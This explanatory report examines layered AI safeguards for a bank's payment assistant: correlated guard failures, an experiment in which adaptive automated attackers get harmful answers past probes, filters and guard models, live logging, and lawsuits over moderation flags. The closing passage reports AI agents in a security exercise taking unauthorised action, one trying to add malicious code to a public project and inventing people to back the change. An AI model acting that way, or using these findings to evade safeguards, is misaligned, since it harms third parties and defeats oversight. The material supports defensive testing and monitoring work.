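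Pairing a judge with simple rules worked much better. Yang's rule layer compares the text of each action with 174 patterns and uses no language model. It missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and together with one of the judges it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g},$$

where $P$ is the share that gets past all the layers and $g$ is the geometric mean of their miss rates. The bank's two guards in the example above would be worth $\ln 0.055/\ln 0.1$, or 1.26 layers. Yang's pairs of judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a judge with the rules was worth about 1.9 to 2.1.

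However, nobody was adapting attacks to these safeguards, and a criminal who knew the rules could devise attacks that avoid them. The rules were not written for cloud computing, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set on that subject. On another team's test set, the rules and the judges failed together more often than independent layers would. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges in the main data but did not have enough evidence to establish that they were independent.

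Layers can be correlated even if they share no parts, because some cases are hard for every layer. Suppose nine in ten forged invoices are crude and one in ten is expertly made. Each of two guards misses 3% of the crude ones and 73% of the expert ones, which averages 10%. Even if the guards fail independently within each group, 5.4% of the forged invoices get past both, and nearly all of those are expert forgeries. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov describe the same pattern in conventional software in *Mitigating potential deviations*. Separate teams of programmers make similar mistakes because the problem is difficult, so using different programs helps, but usually much less than it would if the programs failed independently.

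### One fault that defeats several layers

Layers can also fail together because a single fault disables them all, which engineers call a common cause. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple formula for two layers. If a common cause disables both with probability $q_c$, and otherwise they fail independently with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, then both fail with probability

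$$q_c+(1-q_c)\,q_1q_2.$$

Suppose each of two layers fails 1% of the time on its own, and a common cause makes both fail 0.1% of the time. Both layers then fail together about 0.11% of the time, and the common cause accounts for about ten elevenths of those joint failures. Halving both layers' own failure rates would reduce joint failures by only 7%, while halving the rate of the common cause would reduce them by 45%. The correlation between the layers' failures in this example is only about 0.09, so even a small correlation matters a great deal when miss rates are low.

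At the bank, the common cause might be the customer database. Both guards use it to check whether a payee is new, so if it wrongly lists a criminal's account as familiar, both get the same wrong information. Another might be a cloud outage during which C's software lets payments through unchecked. If the outage lasted 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours, a test with 300 frauds spread over the year would have about a 74% chance of missing it. But a fraudster who noticed the outage could send every fraud during those nine hours.

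Layers that use different technologies can still fail together if they depend on the same equipment further along. Sakharov points out that the collider's monitors detect a stray beam in different ways but may all rely on the same system to dump it, so a failure in that system could make every monitor useless. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems were so similar to the primary ones that they failed in the same way.

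### Seven safeguards on two open models

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on combining AI safeguards. It put seven safeguards around two small models that anyone can download, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. Automated testers tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They knew which safeguards they faced and adapted to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each search three times because chance affects what a tester finds.

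Three measures of joint failure are easy to confuse. Shared vulnerability is whether testers can get the same harmful request past two layers when they tailor a separate prompt to each. Shared misses, which are required for the correlation formula, are single prompts that get past both layers. Stack failure is how often a tester who attacks the assembled system succeeds, and it is the risk a bank would face.

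None of these can replace the others. A fraudster might rewrite a forged invoice to get past either of the bank's guards, even if no single version gets past both. When layers run in sequence, earlier ones can also change what later ones receive, so the assembled system may behave differently from the layers run separately.

This table shows the results for Vicuna with each safeguard on its own. "Tailored attacks" are prompts that the main tester adapted to each safeguard, and the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers but don't block anything themselves.

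| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests blocked | Tailored attacks blocked | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 74% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 0% | 72% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 0% | 0% | 74% | 8% |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 21% | 0% | 75% | 15% |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 89% | 0% | 73% | 26% |
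| Prompt that encourages refusal | n/a | n/a | 75% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | n/a | n/a | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | 98% | 96% | 3% | 26% |

The guard model did nearly all the blocking. The middle-layer probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, seemed effective on plain requests but blocked none of the tailored attacks. The filter for improbable text also blocked none of them, though it blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack.

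Even the guard's result depended on the tester. Another automated tester made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the main one, yet succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the main tester. This other tester succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguards, so the guard may have made little difference to it. The comparison between guarded and unguarded results isn't quite even, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that the tester had already found without one.

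**What the undefended model adds**

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that separate runs of the main tester against Vicuna with no safeguards tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Among the 21 pairs of safeguards, the highest correlation in shared vulnerability was 0.646, and its difference from 0.62 is well within the scatter of the measurements. Among pairs without the guard, differences in how hard it was to get the undefended model to comply with each request accounted for about 71% of the correlation. The layers were not independent, but the experiment gave no evidence that any two kinds of safeguard shared a special weakness.

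Comparison with the undefended model was just as important for interpreting shared misses. On 800 prompts that every layer received, neither the filter for improbable text nor the early-layer probe blocked anything, so the same attacks succeeded as with no safeguards. Their misses therefore had a correlation of exactly 1, which could be mistaken for a serious shared weakness without that comparison. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all those it blocked would have failed anyway.

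Multiplying the layers' miss rates badly underestimates how often attacks succeed if nobody measures the undefended model. The main tester succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards. Six layers that did nothing would each appear to have a 74% miss rate, and multiplying the six rates would predict that 16% of attacks succeed, when the true figure would still be 74%.

**The assembled system**

With all seven layers running, about 2% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded, compared with 3% with the guard alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard and attacked the remaining six together.

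Counting the requests that got past all six layers in separate tests gave a predicted attack success rate of 47%, but 57% of attacks succeeded when the layers ran together. The strongest layer alone let through 65%, so stacking the layers helped, but less than half as much as predicted. In tests of four pairs of layers, no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but some of it probably comes from chance. The correlation formula implies that two runs against the undefended model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, even though each succeeds on 74%. Counting only requests that succeeded in several separate searches therefore makes the predicted success rate too low, even if the layers do nothing. Whatever the cause, the separate tests underestimated the success rate against the assembled system.

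The evidence of interaction is stronger for false refusals. In separate tests, at least one of the seven layers led to a refusal on 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had caused the model to refuse. The result was the same in all three repetitions. On another set of 400 harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, the predicted refusal rate was 90% and the assembled system's actual rate was 99.5%. Ordinary bank customers would see fewer refusals because both sets consist of difficult cases, but testing each layer separately would not show how many refusals to expect.

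**Errors in the grading**

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an AI grader to judge whether each answer was harmful. When they gave it the same prompt twice, its verdict on success changed 4.7% of the time, so they took the majority of five judgments. A grader from another developer agreed with it 78% to 87% of the time on samples of Vicuna's answers.

The main grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. The other grader classed 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting them all as failures would have lowered the main tester's measured success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

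One researcher then labelled 618 answers without seeing the graders' verdicts, concentrating on the difficult ones. The researcher found 494 successful attacks and the graders found 402, so the published success rates may be somewhat low. Using the human labels where they existed raised the rates by up to 6 percentage points. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 74% without safeguards and 3% with the guard, but they could change how the weaker layers rank.

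**How far the results reach**

Both models date from 2023 and are very small by today's standards. The experiment tested only single questions, not long conversations or instructions hidden in documents, so the bank can learn little from it about how often forged invoices would succeed. Its lessons about measurement are more likely to apply to the bank.

Llama-2 refused more readily, and the main tester succeeded on only about 15% of requests without safeguards, so the correlations were too noisy to interpret. After two repetitions they seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but after the third they no longer did. With six layers, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with a predicted 1.3%. With all seven, none of 300 attempts succeeded, but the system also refused every harmless request. Measuring correlation requires safeguards that sometimes fail, so it is hardest in the strongest systems.

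### Comparing weaknesses on paper

A bank can look for shared weaknesses before it has any test data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* looks for them in seven ways of making AI models safe, most of them training methods. It gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together one time in ten billion, but if the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten.

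The study then examines which of seven conditions could defeat each technique, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, or AI systems that collude. Three techniques fit easily into how companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to a model that learns the wrong lesson from its safety training and behaves badly in new situations.

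A more promising pair is debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. According to the study's table, at least one of them covers every condition except learning the wrong lesson. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model or that the two are compatible.

The study describes its analysis as exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, its table lists a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, while its text describes both as possible problems. A larger limitation is that each entry records only whether a weakness is plausible, not how often it arises. Two techniques that share five very rare weaknesses could fail together less often than two that share a single weakness that arises every day. The comparison suggests where to look for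 correlated failures, but it can't provide a value for $\rho$.

The same exercise would still be worth an afternoon of the bank's time. A forged invoice for £400 is too small for clerks to check, and it may also be within C's payment limit. If so, only two of the four layers in the bank's diagram could stop the fraud, A's trained refusals and B's guard. Both are AI models reading the same invoice, so their failures are probably correlated.

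### Is another layer worth having?

A layer can be useful even when its failures correlate with those of other layers. In the example at the start of this section, the extra guard reduced the residual failure rate from 10% to 5.5%, stopping nearly half the frauds that got past B's guard. An extra layer reduces misses whenever it catches something the others let through and doesn't weaken them.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this argument to defend imperfect AI assistants in laboratories. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, Radpour calculates that together they will miss only 6%. That assumes their misses are independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss about 15%, which is still better than the researcher's 20%. But Radpour also warns about people deferring to the AI uncritically. The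 bank's clerks may relax and catch less than they did before if they know a guard has checked each payment.

A layer that catches more failures can still cost more than it saves. For the bank, reducing misses from 10% to 5.5% would save about £82,000 a year. But if the extra guard wrongly flags another 1% of honest requests, clerks must spend 50 hours a day checking about 1,000 more alerts. At £20 an hour, this costs £365,000 a year. The extra guard would therefore be a bad purchase unless most of its false alarms were on requests that B already flags. This kind of correlation between guards is helpful, even though correlation between their misses is harmful.

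Yang's results suggest that the bank should choose a layer for how many failures it catches that the other layers miss, not for its own score. Extra rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang also added either the original rules or a fourth judge to each of the four possible groups of three. In total, the original rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the groups had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22.

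More layers also mean more settings, software and connections that can go wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues support using diverse safeguards but recommend weighing their benefits against the added complexity and new places to attack. The bank might do better to spend the money on repairing B's guard, especially since a determined fraudster may get through several weak layers almost as easily as one.

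Some safety researchers reject the picture of layers with randomly placed holes. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents often arise from how a whole system is organised, including its incentives, communication and management. They say that multiplying the failure rates of components gives a false sense of control, because an accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

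At the bank, for example, a criminal could ask for five payments of £400 instead of one of £2,000. Each payment would be within C's limit and below the amount that clerks check, and B's guard would assess each request separately. The customer would lose £2,000 even though every layer had met its specification.

The objection is right about what component tests can establish, and the 23 unexpected refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment are a small example. Testing the assembled system can find some of these problems, but only if someone thinks to include cases such as split payments, and it won't reveal that a manager has started rewarding clerks for speed.

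Kroll and colleagues prefer to design a hazard out where possible. If the assistant could pay only people the customer had already confirmed in the bank's own app, a forged invoice could not make it pay a stranger, even if B's guard failed to detect the forgery. The bank would still need layers against criminals who take over both the account and the app.

### A test for the bank

The bank can combine these lessons in one set of tests. Suppose it has 1,000 forged invoices based on past frauds and wants to know how well B's guard and the extra guard would perform together.

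1. **Run the assistant with no safeguards.** C sets up a copy with no access to real money and as many layers off as possible, including A's trained refusals if A can supply a version without them. The assistant tries to pay 800 of the invoices. The other 200 fail for unrelated reasons, such as unreadable account numbers, so no layer gets credit for stopping them.
2. **Test each guard alone.** Each one receives the 800 working frauds, and each misses 80.
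3. **Test the guards on the same inputs.** Both guards record a verdict on every invoice, even if the other has already flagged it. The bank then counts the invoices that both missed.
4. **Test the assembled assistant.** C switches everything on in its normal order, and the bank counts how many payments go through. It also sends honest requests to measure false alarms.

The results might look like this.

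| Measurement | Frauds that get through, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| B's guard alone | 80 (10%) |
| Extra guard alone | 80 (10%) |
| Prediction from multiplying the two rates | 8 (1%) |
| Missed by both guards on the same inputs | 44 (5.5%) |
| Paid by the assembled assistant | 52 (6.5%) |

The difference between 8 and 44 comes from correlation, which the bank could not have found from the vendors' separate reports, even if both were accurate. The other 8 payments come from the way C connected the guards. Perhaps the assistant goes ahead if a guard takes more than two seconds to respond, and running both guards slows them down. In that case, changing one setting would help, but retraining the guards would not.

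The bank should use 6.5% as its estimate for frauds like these. If the invoices are independent, the 95% range is roughly 5% to 8%. An adaptive tester should then attack the assembled assistant. The bank should repeat that attack at least three times with different starting points and report the tester's success rate separately from the 6.5%.

The bank also has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. The experiment had no human reviewer to decide the referred cases. The bank has clerks, so it can count a referral as a catch only when a clerk rejects the payment.

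Each verdict needs a record of the model version that produced it. When Yang requested one version of a judge, the service used a different one for 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those only the version field in the record revealed the change. Without this field, a bank comparing its guards might be comparing different systems from one day to the next.

Finally, the bank should deliberately cause shared faults. It can disconnect the guards, give them an out-of-date customer database, or delay their answers, and then send a forged invoice. Sakharov warns that testing a sensor or its logic does not show that the final protective action will happen, so the bank should again check that the money stays in the account.

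## Logging what each layer did in live use

Even a good test uses frauds that the bank chose or wrote. To find out how the layers handle the frauds criminals send, the bank needs to log what each layer received and did for every live request. Without that log, when a customer reports a fraud days later, the bank can tell that something failed but not which layer.

### What a record has to contain

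An entry that reads "request checked, allowed" shows only that a layer ran. Judging whether the layer made the right decision takes more detail. For each layer, the log should hold:

- the input, or a protected reference that lets someone find the original and check it
- the layer's version and the threshold in force at the time
- its score and its decision, with "no answer" recorded as a result of its own
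- what it passed to the next layer
- anything a person did, when they did it, and what they could see
- an identifier that stays with the request from one company to the next.

The score is easy to leave out of the log, but the bank will need it later to test other thresholds. Suppose B's guard flags requests that score 0.80 or more, and six of the last ten frauds it missed scored between 0.60 and 0.80. From the log, the bank can see that a threshold of 0.60 would have caught those six, and it can count how many more honest requests the guard would have flagged. If B had logged only "allowed", the bank would have to rerun the old requests, perhaps on a version of the guard that B has withdrawn.

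The companies need a shared identifier because each usually numbers requests in its own way. The assistant handles more than one request a second on average, so nobody can reliably match the companies' records by time. The bank's app should create one identifier when a request arrives, and every company should store it beside its own number and pass it on. W3C Trace Context is an existing web standard for this. An agent can turn one request into several payments, so each payment needs its own number too. A coded customer number would also let the bank spot split payments.

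### One payment, four companies

Suppose a customer uploads a roofer's invoice for £2,400 and asks the assistant to pay it. A criminal has forged the invoice with a different account number. C's rules hold any payment above £500 until a clerk approves it. Every record below has the identifier R-58213. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the message and invoice, and changes if anyone alters either.

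| Time | Company and layer | Input | Version and threshold | Score and decision | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Bank, app | Message and invoice, fingerprint 9c41 | App 8.3 | Accepted | Both files to B, with "payee known" from the customer database |
| 10:14:03 | B, guard model | Fingerprint 9c41, "payee known" | Guard 4.2, threshold 0.80 | 0.62, allowed | Both files to A |
| 10:14:06 | A, model | Fingerprint 9c41 | Model version of 2 November | No refusal | Proposed payment of £2,400 and a summary to C |
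| 10:14:07 | C, permission limits | Proposed payment | Rules 17, limit £500 | Over the limit, held | Payment and summary to the bank |
| 10:21:40 | Bank, clerk 12 | Summary on screen, invoice not opened | Procedure 3 | Approved after nine seconds | £2,400 to the payment system |

When the roofer complains that no money has arrived, the bank can work out what happened. The guard checked the invoice and missed the fraud, but the customer database had wrongly listed the payee as known. The bank can rerun the same invoice through guard 4.2 with the payee marked as new. If the score rises above 0.80, the database needs repair more urgently than the guard does. C's limit worked, but the clerk saw only the assistant's summary, so the approval screen also needs to change.

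Without B's record, the bank could not tell whether the guard missed a fraud or never saw it, and so whether to improve the guard or the connection to it. Without A's record, nobody would know whether the model copied the account number from the forged invoice or got it wrong by itself. Without C's record, the bank could not show what C sent to the clerk or whether somebody had raised the limit that morning. Without the clerk's record, nobody could tell whether a clerk approved the payment or the software released it after waiting too long. If only the identifier were missing, all four companies would have accurate records but no reliable way to link them.

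Of all the rows, ordinary software logs are most likely to lack the clerk's. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that current logs concentrate on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible, or from how people delegate work, supervise it and correct mistakes. The paper proposes a minimum record of these interactions. For the bank, this would mean recording that the clerk clicked "approve" without ever opening the invoice.

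### Coverage and response

A guard's miss rate covers only the requests that reach it, and flagging a request does not by itself stop the payment. The bank therefore has to measure coverage and response separately. The share of frauds that a layer actually stops is

$$s=c\,d\,r.$$

Here $c$ is the share of frauds that reach the layer, $d$ is the share of those that it flags, and $r$ is the share of flagged frauds that a person or program stops in time. The bank can safely multiply these shares, unlike the miss rates of separate layers, because it measures each one only on the frauds that reached that stage. If the shares are 90%, 90% and 80%, the layer stops about 65% of frauds. B could truthfully report a 10% miss rate even though about 35% of frauds would go through unless another layer caught them.

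The guard's own log can't show low coverage, because it has no entries for requests that never reached the guard. The bank has to count from another source, such as its payment ledger. If the ledger shows 2,000 payments made through the assistant and B has verdicts for 1,960 of them, coverage is 98%. Coverage of frauds could be lower if the other 40 payments are unusual. For example, the guard may read typed text but skip photographs. Criminals who discover this will send photographs, and if three of the day's ten frauds arrive that way, the guard covers only 70% of the frauds.

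Response often fails for lack of time. If the bank has 40 hours of clerks' time each day, they can check about 800 of the guard's 1,010 daily alerts. If they take alerts in the order they arrive, the other 210 will include about two frauds. The log should also record whether an unanswered alert holds the payment or lets it through, because that setting determines what happens to those two. The bank should report the share of alerts that clerks dealt with before the money left, since an average response time can look excellent if it leaves out the alerts that nobody opened.

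### Flags without intervention in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine's lawsuit against OpenAI involves this difference between detection and response. They sued in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message in Adam's conversations with ChatGPT in real time and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could do so and already blocked requests for copyrighted text.

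If this is right, the system detected a good deal, but the response was inadequate. The complaint also says that a photograph Adam uploaded on the day he died, which the lawyers present as the clearest warning, scored 0% for self-harm risk, so fixing the response to flags would not have helped with that image.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. In the filing, OpenAI also noted that he told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* also quotes OpenAI's defence that his "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT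 caused or contributed to the harm.

Telling someone to seek help is a response, so the two sides partly disagree about what kind of response was enough. Their figures don't show how often a flag led to a response. The 100 or more referrals may have followed flagged messages, unflagged ones or both. A joined log would show the threshold behind each flag, what the system did next and whether any person saw it. It would also show when the system produced each score. The complaint takes the photograph's score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that outside developers can use too. A score computed after the death would show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems detected at the time.

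Anyone reading messages one at a time would miss the alleged rise in weekly flags. The complaint quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI has since described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Live logs also need to cover long interactions, which means linking a user's messages over weeks.

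Companies also have to decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of flag. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI flagged threats to harm other people, but did not at that time refer self-harm conversations to law enforcement. In later lawsuits involving a threat to others, families of people killed or injured in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after the shooter's account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI had detected the threat but still needed to report it.

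*Raine* is still unresolved, so the flag counts remain allegations. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) listed it in a group of ChatGPT product liability cases, which the court then handled together. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers that August. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that, as of 1 December, the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

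### Estimating what nobody caught

Logs record what the layers flagged, and customers report some of the frauds that got through. The bank can estimate the unreported frauds by reviewing a random sample of passed requests, planting test cases, or comparing the results of two detectors.

**Random review** is simple but weak when fraud is rare. Suppose that one of the roughly 99,000 requests that pass every layer each day is fraudulent. A clerk who reviewed 1,000 of them a day would find a fraud about once every three months. If the clerk reviewed 3,000 and found none, the rule of three would justify concluding only that fewer than 0.1% of passed requests are fraudulent. That would allow for up to 99 missed frauds a day, far more than the ten that criminals attempt.

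The bank can learn more by reviewing a larger share of the requests where fraud is more likely. Suppose that over ten days, 10,000 passed requests score between 0.50 and 0.80. Clerks review one in five of them and find two frauds, so about ten frauds probably got through in that range. With only two found, the true figure could be several times higher or lower, but this review is still far more informative than reviewing 2,000 requests picked from all traffic.

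The bank should also sample some low-scoring requests, especially those with other warning signs, such as a new payee. If it reviewed only requests near the threshold, it would miss cases like the photograph in *Raine*, which allegedly scored 0%. Clerks will also miss some of the frauds they review. If they recognise only half, the bank has to double its estimate.

**Planted cases** avoid that problem because the bank knows which ones are frauds. If it plants 100 over three months and 15 get through, the miss rate for frauds of that kind is 15%, with a 95% range of about 9% to 24%. Planted cases also test the log, because the bank knows each case's identifier and which companies should have recorded it. If the log has no entry from B for a planted fraud, there is a gap in coverage or in B's record-keeping.

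**Capture-recapture** comes from ecology. To estimate the fish in a pond, a researcher catches some, marks them, releases them and later catches another batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. With two fraud detectors, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of frauds each detector catches and $m$ is the number that both catch. Suppose criminals attempt 100 frauds in ten days, and the two detectors catch 80 and 60. The bank does not know that the true total is 100. What it concludes depends on the overlap.

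| Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Actually missed by both | Missed according to the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 98 | 2 | about 16 |
| 48 | 92 | 8 | 8 |
| 55 | 85 | 15 | about 2 |

If the detectors are independent, the second catches 60% of the 80 frauds the first caught, or 48, and the method gives the right answer. In the last row, the detectors' misses are correlated. Both detectors miss 15 frauds, but the estimated total is $80\times60/55$, or about 87, so the bank thinks only about two got away. As the detectors' weaknesses become more alike, more frauds get through while the estimated number of missed frauds falls.

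The last row corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36, slightly less than that between Yang's two AI judges from one vendor. The bank should therefore treat the estimate from two AI detectors as a minimum. Pairing an AI detector with a very different check, such as rules about payment history, would make the estimate more believable.

Customer complaints are a useful check on the estimate. If the method estimates two missed frauds and customers report nine that neither detector flagged, the estimate is too low. But complaints cannot replace the second detector. Customers rarely complain about a fraud when the guard stopped the payment, so the overlap would be close to zero however many frauds there were. Both detectors have to judge the same requests before either can block them. Someone must also confirm which flagged requests were frauds, or false alarms that the detectors share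 will count as overlap.

### Changing, keeping and reading the log

The company whose layer failed often holds the only record of the failure. After the roofing fraud, B might prefer its log to show that the guard never received the invoice.

Each record can include a fingerprint of the record before it, so that if B altered an old entry, every later fingerprint would stop matching. B could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to the bank at the end of each day. This makes later changes detectable, but it does not prove that B recorded the right score or recorded every request. Comparing B's entries with C's count of requests sent can reveal omissions.

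A customer may have a right to have data deleted, but deleting a chained record breaks the chain. The companies can avoid this by storing the messages elsewhere and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. If the fingerprints are plain ones, anyone who suspects that a customer typed "pay £400 to J. Smith" can still compute the fingerprint of that sentence and see whether it matches.

The bank can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to each request before B computes the fingerprint. B keeps the fingerprint and deletes both the message and the random value. In a dispute, the bank produces both, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the bank has not altered the message. If the bank later deletes its copies, the fingerprint is practically useless to a snooper. However, B cannot investigate its own misses until the bank gives it the original requests.

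Deciding how long to keep records is harder. Six months of the assistant's traffic comes to about 18 million requests, full of names, debts and account numbers that a thief could use. But harm can take a long time to surface. A company that deleted logs after six months would have lost flags from December 2024 by the end of June 2025, about two months before the Raines sued. The bank could keep messages for a few months and scores, versions and decisions for several years. It could also save the full record of every confirmed fraud and of a small random sample of everything else. Without that sample of ordinary requests, the bank could not later work out false alarm rates.

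Vendors also have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. If B reveals exact scores, a criminal who obtains them can adjust an invoice until its score falls, and a competitor can train a copy of the guard. B might give the bank only the decision and the version number, which would let the bank measure a miss rate but not choose a better threshold. As a compromise, B could encrypt the scores and let an agreed outsider decrypt them after an incident. B has little reason to withhold the version number, since it need not disclose how the guard works.

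### European rules and an international standard

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include credit scoring systems but may not include a payment assistant. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale and oversee its operation. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act does not specify what data to record. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

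Article 12 contains one detailed list of what to log, covering the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It applies only to remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents a version of this list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general. A bank that copied the guide's list would record when the assistant was in use, but not the guard's version, threshold or score.

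Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also sets a six-month minimum for deployers.

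Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. That limit is sensible for a single company, but it leaves a gap in a chain of four companies. If C is the assistant's provider and B stores the guard's verdicts on its own servers, C's duty to keep logs does not cover those verdicts. C could comply fully and still be unable to show what the guard did with the roofer's invoice.

An international standard may supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common logging capabilities and requirements, and an information model, which is an agreed structure for the records. BSI released the draft in Britain in November 2025 as *BS EN ISO/IEC 24970 Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). A project page from Germany's standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging* (2026), calls the standard ISO/IEC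 24970:2026, which suggests that the international text is complete or nearly so. The page lists the European version as a final draft, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's 2025 draft gives a European publication date of 14 June 2027.

The bank does not need to wait for it. It can send C and the vendors the list of fields it wants, plant a forged invoice the following week, and check whether A, B and C each return a record with the same identifier.

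## Recording and investigating incidents so that they test the layers

Once the companies can match their log entries, the bank can treat every real fraud as a test of its layers. To do this, it needs an incident record, which is a structured account of which layers were present in a failure or near miss and what each one did. The statement "A customer lost £2,400 through the assistant" describes only the harm, and doesn't show whether the bank has four weak layers or a single wrong setting.

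### What the record needs

For each layer, the record should show whether the layer stopped the fraud, let it through, never received it, or was switched off. Only frauds that the layer received and let through count towards its miss rate.

The record should also show who noticed the failure, how long that took, and how long the bank then needed to prevent further harm. The bank should record near misses too, which are frauds that get past at least one layer before another stops them. Nobody loses money in a near miss, so nobody complains, but it is just as good evidence about the layer that missed the fraud. The bank also needs to count the frauds that reached each layer over the same period, because the number of failures means little without that total.

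For the roofer's forged invoice, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | Request R-58213: the assistant paid £2,400 to a criminal |
| Guard model (B) | Received the invoice and let it through, scoring 0.62 against a threshold of 0.80. The customer database wrongly listed the payee as known. With the payee marked as new, the score was 0.88. |
| Model (A) | Received the invoice and did not refuse |
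| Permission limits (C) | Held the payment for approval, as intended |
| Clerk (bank) | Approved after nine seconds without opening the invoice |
| Layers switched off | None |
| Noticed by | The roofer, six days later; no layer raised an alert |
| Further harm stopped | Two hours after the complaint, when the bank blocked the payee |
| Known frauds in the same 30 days | 300 reached the guard, which let 30 through. The model refused 6 of those. The limits held 10 of the other 24, and clerks rejected 8 of the 10. |
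| Changes | Database corrected; approval screen now shows the invoice; retest with planted frauds in 30 days |

The guard missed 30 of the 300 frauds, or 10%. Sixteen of those cost a customer money and 14 were near misses, so if the bank recorded only losses, it would count only 16 misses. The clerks missed two of ten. With so few cases, the 95% range for their miss rate runs from about 3% to 56%, so the bank can't yet tell whether they do better or worse than the guard.

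The *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives many of these details for a hacking exercise in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse classifiers for the exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to support the change, which a human maintainer rejected.

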